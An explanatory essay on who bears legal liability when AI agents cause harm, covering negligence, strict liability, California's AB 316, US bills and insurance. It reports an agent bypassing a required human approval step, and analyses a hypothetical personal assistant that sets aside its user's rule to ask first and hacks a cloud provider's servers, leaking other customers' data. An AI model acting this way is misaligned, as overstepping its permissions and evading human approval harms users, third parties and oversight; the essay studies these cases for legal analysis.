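The result can depend on how broadly a court describes the type of harm. If the court describes it as a leak of confidential information, the $200,000 rise in the land price is recoverable, because an agent that can read a mailbox might foreseeably cause such a leak. The loss is probably too remote if the court describes the harm as a rise in the price of land. The broader description seems fairer here, since the company gave the agent access to private messages and a tool for writing to strangers. But if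 courts always chose the broadest description, "financial loss", the remoteness rule would hardly limit liability.

The related test in contract law is whether the parties could reasonably have had the loss in mind when they made the contract. A company that charges $40 a month to order stationery probably wasn't thinking of design competitions, so the practice would struggle to recover its $6,000 unless it had mentioned the deadline when it subscribed.

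If everyone already knows that agents are unpredictable, as some members of the group argued, even a strange outcome might count as foreseeable. The group had heard of an agent that fixed a software bug but needed approval from the head of engineering to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a way around the approval step. A company that knows of such cases can foresee that an agent may evade a safeguard, but not what type of harm will follow.

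### An assistant that broke into a server

IMDA's group tested these rules on a hypothetical case. Company Y offers the public a personal assistant that can operate a computer. The company's terms permit everyday tasks such as restaurant bookings, forbid illegal uses, and warn that the agent may act unexpectedly and that users remain responsible for what it does.

Alice gives the assistant a secure link to a document that a cloud provider, Z, stores for her. The document contains her name, phone number and card details, including a payment limit. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact, such as buying something or opening sensitive data she hasn't already authorised.

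She asks the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance then, as its service agreement allows, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get the data. Z suffers more downtime and loses money. The agent also accidentally makes other customers' documents public, and criminals use the leaked data to steal some of those customers' identities.

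In its written reasoning, the agent described the break-in as a high-impact action that it would normally have raised with Alice. The agent went ahead because she was asleep and the class might soon be full. Z and the customers whose data leaked want compensation.

The group considered in detail what care each party should have taken. The table summarises the group's answers and shows how its more general remarks on duty, causation and remoteness apply to each possible defendant.

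| Actor | Duty of care | Possible breach | Causation | Remoteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Harm is foreseeable, but the developer has no direct relationship with Z | Poor training in following instructions, weak guardrails against illegal acts, or silence about known gaps | The model chose the break-in, but other companies' design choices also affected its behaviour | A break-in is a big step from ordinary use of a model |
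| Tool supplier | As for the model developer | None obvious, since the tool worked correctly, unless it should have blocked a site known to be harmful | The tool carried out the agent's clicks | The same difficulty |
| Company Y | It was arguably best placed to prevent the harm, but may still not be close enough to Z | Too little testing for unsafe behaviour, or no effective approval feature | An approval step the agent couldn't skip might have stopped it | A break-in is a big step from booking a class |
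| Alice | She had no direct dealings with the other customers, and only ordinary ones with Z | Failing to set limits or watch the agent | Her instruction seems to have made no difference | The same difficulty |
| Z, towards its other customers | Probably yes, since it stored their documents | Security below the industry standard | Weak security would have let the agent in | Little difficulty, because leaks are a typical result of a break-in |

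Z and its customers must first establish that Company Y owed them a duty. If Company Y owes a duty to anyone its agent might hack, it owes one to almost everyone with a computer. The group argued for a duty because companies build these products for large-scale use and people already expect them to fix security flaws. Some members also argued that a company with more control over an agent is closer to its potential victims, but neither argument establishes a limit to the duty.

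Alice probably wasn't careless. The group suggested comparing her with a "reasonable non-technical user" because Company Y sells to the general public. She set a clear rule and repeated it with each task. She could have stayed awake and watched the screen, but then there would have been little point in using the agent. Gabison and Xian explain that in the United States a principal can be liable for carelessly choosing an agent unfit for the task or for failing to supervise it. Booking a class is an ordinary use of a personal assistant, so a claim against her for a careless choice would be weak.

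Her case on causation is also strong if the agent's written reasoning is accurate. In that reasoning, the agent referred to her rule and set it aside, so a stricter wording would probably have failed too. An expert could test this by rerunning the task with different wordings of her rule, on a copy of the system that can't reach real servers.

Z is both a claimant and a possible defendant in the case. The service agreement allowed Z's maintenance, and the group assumed that Z's security met industry standards. If the security had fallen short, a court could reduce Z's compensation for its own carelessness, and the customers could sue Z. The group wasn't sure whether companies like Z should now take special precautions against agents, such as tests that only people can pass. The answer may depend on whether Z knew or wanted agents to use its service.

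Everyone may therefore have taken reasonable care. The developer may have trained the model to obey users and tested it for illegal behaviour, and Company Y may have tested the agent and warned its users. The tool supplier's software worked, Alice gave sensible instructions, and Z secured its servers. The break-in could still happen because safeguards reduce unsafe behaviour but do not eliminate it, and a general-purpose agent meets situations that no test covered.

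Company Y's part of this account is the weakest. Alice's rule was only an instruction, and Company Y could have added a program that required her approval before the agent used a login or opened a server it hadn't used before. Company Y could reply that an assistant meant for any everyday task constantly visits new websites, and that users would soon approve everything. That is a fair objection to asking about every website, but a much weaker one to asking before the agent gets around a login. However, a program may not always recognise such an attempt, and in that case Company Y might have done all it reasonably could.

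Remoteness also depends on when the break-in happens. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore writes that nobody could have predicted the hack. That claim was easier to defend in May 2026, when IMDA published the case. That summer, intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came to light. Although those models were taking part in security tests, a company that releases a computer-operating agent after those disclosures would find it much harder to call a break-in unforeseeable.

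If a court nevertheless found that everyone had taken reasonable care, Z would have to pay for its own downtime, and the customers whose identities were stolen would have no one to sue for negligence except the criminals.

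## Who bears a loss that reasonable care did not prevent

Some losses happen even when everyone takes reasonable care, and the break-in by Alice's assistant may have been one. The purchasing agent causes smaller losses of this kind every week. If it gets 14 orders in 1,000 wrong, as the software company declares, and no affordable change would lower that rate, those mistakes cost somebody money even though nobody is to blame.

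IMDA's group agreed that a liability rule should hold people accountable for their faults, compensate victims and deter harmful conduct, without discouraging innovation. When nobody is at fault, the first aim does not determine who should bear the victim's loss. Either the provider or the principal must cover it, or the victim must bear it.

### The case for making the provider pay

The argument has five premises:

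1. The provider shapes the agent. It chooses the model and the tools, writes the standing instructions and decides when the agent must ask.
2. It sells the agent knowing that some of its actions will surprise everyone, and its tests show roughly how often.
3. It profits from sales that expose other people to this risk.
4. It can raise its price slightly, so that all its customers share the cost of a mistake that would otherwise fall on one person.
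5. A business that knowingly creates a risk for profit, and can spread the cost, should pay for the harm even if it was careful.

The first four are true of most providers, although a provider that rents its model shapes less of the agent. The fifth is a moral claim, and anyone who thinks only wrongdoers owe compensation will reject it.

The law already imposes liability without fault in some cases. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a mill owner's reservoir burst and flooded a neighbouring mine, and the House of Lords held him liable although he had not been careless himself. Some members of IMDA's group thought water escaping from a reservoir was a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of treating agents as dangerous things. The argument for spreading losses goes back at least to *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a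 waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that such an injury can overwhelm the victim, whereas the manufacturer can insure against it and pass the cost on to the public.

Covering the purchasing agent's mistakes would cost a modest amount. Suppose a wrong order costs the customer $20 on average, after returns. About 140 of the 10,000 monthly orders go wrong, so the losses total $2,800 a month, or $5.60 for each of the software company's 500 customers. The company could reimburse every loss and raise its price from $40 to about $46.

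Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity companies take on. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Steven Shavell showed that under a negligence rule, companies can take proper care and still do too much of the activity, because they don't pay for the accidents that remain. A provider that had to pay for those accidents might decide not to offer some tasks, such as ordering fire doors. But potential victims would then have less reason to limit their own exposure, as Shavell also showed.

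### Objections to strict liability for providers

Members of IMDA's group worried that the liability would have no limit. Strict liability traditionally applies to activities whose dangers are fairly well defined, such as blasting, but an agent that can use the web could harm almost anyone in almost any way. The leaked building plans added $200,000 to the price of the client's site, and a claim for that amount would take most of the $240,000 the software company earns in subscriptions each year. Small providers might leave the market or never enter it, and customers would have fewer agents to choose from.

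However, providers partly decide how open-ended their liability is. An agent that can only fill in order forms at twelve approved sellers has few ways to hurt a stranger. A provider that had to pay for unforeseen harm would have a reason to keep its agent that narrow, and the group counted tighter product scope among the benefits of strict liability. Narrowing the agent doesn't help the provider of a general-purpose assistant, whose customers are paying for its breadth.

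The rule could also make users careless. If the company refunds every mistake, the office manager has little reason to check that "the upstairs printer" is clear or to read an order before she approves it. A court can reduce compensation when the claimant was careless, as the EU's Product Liability Directive allows. But the parties then have to argue about the claimant's conduct, which makes the rule less simple.

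Some members objected that strict liability treats a provider that invests in testing and safeguards the same as one that doesn't. The legal rule does treat them the same, but the provider whose agent makes more errors pays more in refunds. If a rival's agent gets 28 orders in 1,000 wrong, the rival would have to refund $11.20 per customer each month, twice what the software company pays, so good testing would still save money. That saving depends on customers claiming refunds, though, and few people will pursue a $20 loss unless the refund is automatic. The incentive to test is also weak for disasters so rare that a careless provider may never have one.

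Other members of the group thought it would be unfair to excuse a careful provider altogether, because it still chose to release an agent it knew was unpredictable. This argument works best for harm to outsiders, because a customer who read an honest product page also knew that the agent was unpredictable.

### What a principal accepts by delegating

The case for making the principal pay starts from the office manager's choice. She could have ordered the toner herself, but she gave the job to software to save time, and the product page told her that it would get some orders wrong. Someone who knowingly takes the benefit of an arrangement should also bear its ordinary costs. Employers already pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, although English law doesn't extend that rule to software.

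*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* gives this view a theoretical basis in Promise Theory, a way of modelling systems whose parts act independently. The theory's basic rule is that no agent, whether a person, company or program, can make a promise on behalf of another. An agent can only declare what it intends to do, and the recipient decides whether to rely on that declaration.

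The paper derives its Downstream Principle from this rule. In a chain of suppliers, the last recipient makes the final choice and can refuse an offer or line up a second supplier in case the first fails. The model only recommends an action, so the wrapper is responsible for accepting the recommendation. The user in turn accepts what the wrapper offers and has "the final responsibility for using the entire chain of service". By agreeing to the terms of use, she also takes responsibility for using the service safely, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs.

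The paper nevertheless leaves the wrapper responsible for harm to the user and to third parties, and it accepts that negligence anywhere in the chain can shift the blame. It also treats justice as a question for each society to decide. The principle identifies who had the last choice, but concluding that this person should pay also requires the premise that having the last choice is a good enough reason to bear the loss.

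That extra premise is doubtful for the purchasing agent, because the office manager's last real choice was to subscribe. The agent places orders without asking, so she never has the chance to refuse the wrong cartridge. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives a similar example, in which a user who has accepted a booking service asks its agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected or agreed to.

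Alice may also have had little choice about the terms, because small customers can rarely negotiate them. An honest product page helps only with mistakes that the provider can describe. A customer who reads "wrong item in 14 of 1,000 orders" knows what to expect, but Alice would not have learned from any product page that her assistant might break into a server.

Taken literally, the Downstream Principle also leads to odd results. The paper makes tools responsible for the access they grant, since they receive the agent's requests. By that reasoning, the cloud company would share the blame for letting the intruder in. The florist's website crashed because it shared a server with the stationer's. She accepted nothing, so the principle gives no reason why she should bear the loss.

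The case for making the principal bear the loss is strongest when the alternative is the seller. If either the practice or the stationer has to pay for a wrong order, there is more reason for the practice to pay, because only the practice chose to use the agent.

For small, frequent mistakes, it makes little difference whether the practice or the software company bears the loss. With 20 orders a month, wrong orders would cost the practice an average of $5.60 a month, and the company would have to raise its price by the same amount to cover them. The office manager would be choosing between a $40 service without refunds and one for about $46 with them, and either is fair if she knows the error rate. Who bears the loss matters much more when losses are rare and large, or when the customer cannot estimate them.

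### Leaving the loss where it falls

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, defended the traditional rule in *The Common Law* (1881). He argued that a loss from an accident should stay with the person who suffers it, because the legal process for shifting losses is expensive and should be used only when shifting them does some clear good. Making a careful person pay only moves the loss to someone else who did nothing wrong, after both sides have paid lawyers and experts.

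The rule also leaves people free to act. Without it, a provider that had met every reasonable standard could never be sure it had done enough, because almost everything useful causes some harm. Potential victims can often insure themselves. The cloud company knows what an hour of downtime costs it, so it can buy suitable cover more easily than Company Y, which doesn't know whom its assistant might harm.

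Most of IMDA's group thought the common law could deal with many cases involving agents, adapting as it has to earlier technology. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, likewise praised its flexibility at a US Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). But he also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so he evidently didn't think fault-based rules would be enough.

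Courts would often leave a loss with the victim because she couldn't prove fault, even if the provider had been careless. Some members of IMDA's group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to identify what went wrong inside a trained model. The rule is fair to a provider that was careful, but it would equally protect a careless provider whose traces show nothing useful.

It is also hard on people who never chose the risk. Dickinson Wright describes a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, that involved hundreds of packages and forced the registry to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later linked the attack to a swarm of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating. Whoever was responsible, the registry had not saved any time by using an agent, and it had no product page to consult.

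The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) that people who impose similar risks on one another, as drivers do, can fairly bear their own losses when nobody is careless. He thought someone who imposes a risk that others don't impose in return, such as a pilot flying over houses, should pay even without fault. The florist exposes nobody to an agent, so on his view she has a good claim against those who expose her to one. Her claim would weaken if everyone, including florists, came to use equally risky agents.

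These arguments support treating customers and strangers differently. A customer who knew the error rate can fairly bear the ordinary mistakes, and the seller should be able to hold the customer to a mistaken order unless the seller had reason to suspect the mistake. A stranger should be able to recover from the provider, which profits from the risk and can spread the cost. The remaining difficulty is making the provider pay strangers without exposing it to unlimited claims.

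### Compromise rules

IMDA's group discussed several ways to limit strict liability or replace it with a milder rule. The table applies them to the two running examples, assuming that every party was careful and could prove it.

| Rule | Wrong $60 cartridge | Break-in by Alice's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for high-risk uses only | The practice bears the loss | Depends on how the law defines "high-risk" |
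| Strict liability up to a cap | The software company pays | Company Y pays up to the cap, and the victims bear the rest |
| Strict liability only where the agent's user is a consumer | The practice bears the loss, because it is a business | Company Y pays |
| Presumption that the provider was at fault | The software company rebuts it, so the practice bears the loss | Company Y rebuts it, so the victims bear the loss |
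| Provider pays first and recovers from others | The software company pays and has nobody to recover from | Company Y pays and has nobody to recover from except the hackers' equivalent of a thief, its own agent |

A rule for high-risk uses has some precedent. American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* defines as uncommon activities that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Buying stationery with an agent falls far short of that definition. But Alice's assistant was booking a class, which nobody would list as a dangerous use either. The law would have to classify agents by what they can do, such as operate a computer and run code, rather than by the task they are performing.

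A cap makes the risk easier to insure. The group considered a fixed sum and a limit based on how far the victim is from the agent, which it described as "one-hop, two-hop". The cloud company would presumably be one hop from Company Y's agent, and the cloud company's customers would be two hops away. A one-hop limit would exclude the people whose identities criminals stole, who are probably the least able to absorb the loss. A fixed sum for each victim seems fairer.

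Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline must compensate a passenger injured in an accident up to a threshold of roughly $200,000, whether or not it was careless. It can avoid paying anything above that by proving that it wasn't negligent. A similar rule for agents could make the provider pay the first $10,000 of any stranger's loss, and the rest only if it couldn't show that it had been careful. The florist would be fully compensated, and a provider with good records would know its maximum liability to each victim, though not how many victims there might be.

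Without such a threshold, a presumption still leaves the victim to bear the loss if the provider proves that it took care. It does help victims who would otherwise lose for lack of evidence, and it gives the provider a strong reason to keep good traces. The European Commission proposed a presumption of causation for AI claims in its 2022 draft AI Liability Directive, but abandoned the draft in 2025.

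Britain already makes insurers pay first for accidents caused by self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. A policy can exclude the owner's own claim if she altered the software without permission or ignored an update that she should have known was critical for safety.

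IMDA's group warned that choosing the company that pays first would be complicated, and that later disputes over contributions could take a long time. The agent provider is a sensible choice because outsiders can identify it more easily than the model developer or the tool supplier. But when nobody was at fault, the provider has nobody to recover from and bears the whole loss. Legislators who make the provider pay first would therefore be imposing strict liability on it, and they should cap that liability at the same time.

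None of these rules helps much with a $60 dispute if the claim costs more than $60 to bring. In its *AI Liability Report* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation suggested simpler and faster ways for consumers to settle AI disputes. It also raised the possibility of separate rules for each sector and asked for further study of how to combine different approaches to liability for agents.

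### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It covers those who use AI as well as those who develop it, so it applies to the architecture practice as much as to the software company.

Under AB 316, a defendant may still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability and the argument that somebody else was at fault. In Alice's case, Company Y couldn't escape liability by saying that the assistant had decided on the break-in by itself, but it could argue that it had tested the assistant properly and that nobody could have foreseen a break-in. If the court agreed, the victims would lose, so AB 316 doesn't determine who bears a loss when everyone was careful.

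Dickinson Wright reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws, and rejects any defence that "an AI did it". Without that defence, the argument turns to whether OpenAI took reasonable care. OpenAI has responded with evidence that it did. It published a technical report on its agents' intrusions, slowed development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards. A court would need this evidence to decide whether the company was at fault, but the evidence doesn't help a victim if the court finds no fault.

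### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The bill announced by Senators Hawley and Murphy on 1 October 2026 deals only with hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* summarises its main provisions:

- Operators would come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and didn't put reasonable safeguards in place.
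- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers who commit or attempt hacking offences.

The bill addresses a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional access. A company whose agent breaks into a server may not know about it. At the Senate hearing, Ohm also said that having to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, which legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

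The bill's standards are still based on fault, including whether safeguards were reasonable. Hawley's summary of his view, "if you break it, you pay for it", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, describes strict liability instead. Under the bill, a developer that installed reasonable safeguards would apparently not be liable even if its agent crashed a hospital's systems. If the final text follows MeriTalk's summary, courts would also have to decide what it means for an agent, which has no state of mind in law, to cause damage "recklessly". They could do so by looking at the operator's conduct.

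The bill has not become law. MeriTalk's headline says the senators introduced it, but the article and Murphy's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, say they announced it. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright wrote about what would happen "if it passes" and noted that the United States had no federal statute on liability for AI agents. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation, and most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China.

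### Other proposals in Congress

Hawley had earlier joined Senator Dick Durbin in proposing the AI LEAD Act, which would cover more kinds of harm. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, the bill would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims. The bill's table of contents, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, lists separate sections on the liability of developers and deployers, and a part on "unconscionable liability limitations" that appears to be aimed at one-sided contract terms.

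Classifying an agent as a product wouldn't automatically make its provider liable for mistakes that reasonable care did not prevent. In most American states, a claimant who attacks a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is close to proving negligence. But when an item departs from its intended design, as with an exploding bottle, the manufacturer is liable even if it took all possible care. A claimant could argue that an agent's one wrong order among 1,000 resembles the faulty bottle. The provider would reply that every customer received the same software and that occasional mistakes are part of its design. The outcome could depend on which description the court accepts.

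Other proposals are at an earlier stage or do not address liability. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat circulated a draft on 7 October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Senate bill S. 5051 would have the federal standards agency, NIST, identify or develop standards for how users give agents limited permission and withdraw it, and for verifying an agent's identity and actions. Davis Wright Tremaine lists liability for an agent's mistaken or unauthorised acts among the questions the bill raises. Better records of permission would show whether a user authorised a hotel booking, but would not determine who pays when the user authorised a booking and the agent chose badly.

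### Voluntary cover and insurance

Some companies accept losses that no statute assigns to them. American Express, for example, covers mistakes by registered shopping agents. A card network can do this well because it can spread the cost across many purchases and refuse to register agents that make too many mistakes. The cover doesn't extend to unregistered agents, which may be riskier.

A provider can also take on part of the risk through its prices. When Intercom launched its customer service agent, Fin, in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each question the agent resolved and nothing for the rest. Intercom bore the cost of failed attempts, but not the harm from a wrong answer that a customer accepted as correct. The software company could go further by selling the $46 subscription with automatic refunds alongside the $40 one. If it believed its error rate, it would expect to lose nothing on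 the offer, and customers would have a reason to trust the figure.

Refunds can't cover a $200,000 claim, but insurance might. If one provider in 200 faces such a claim each year, the average annual cost is $1,000 per provider. A $1,500 premium, which would also cover the insurer's expenses, would add $3 a year to each of the software company's 500 subscriptions. Insurers could also charge less for agents with narrow permissions, which would reward careful providers more directly than a court case would.

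Insuring these losses works only if the claims are largely independent of one another. Many providers rent the same few models, so one faulty update could cause hundreds of claims in the same week. Insurers face a similar problem with floods, which damage a whole town at once, and they usually respond with caps, exclusions or high prices. Small providers may therefore find it hardest to get cover for faults in the models they rent, which they can do least to prevent.

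The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that insurers at Lloyd's of London had begun to offer a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The insurer assesses how well the tool works at the outset and pays if a decline from that level leads to a loss. Such a policy would help if the purchasing agent's error rate doubled after an update. It would probably not cover losses from the 14 mistakes in 1,000 that the company had declared all along, which remain despite careful work.

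Other insurers are moving to restrict coverage for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that let insurers exclude claims arising from generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The clauses took effect in January 2026. A business that relies on its existing policy should check for such a clause before it gives an agent access to the company card.
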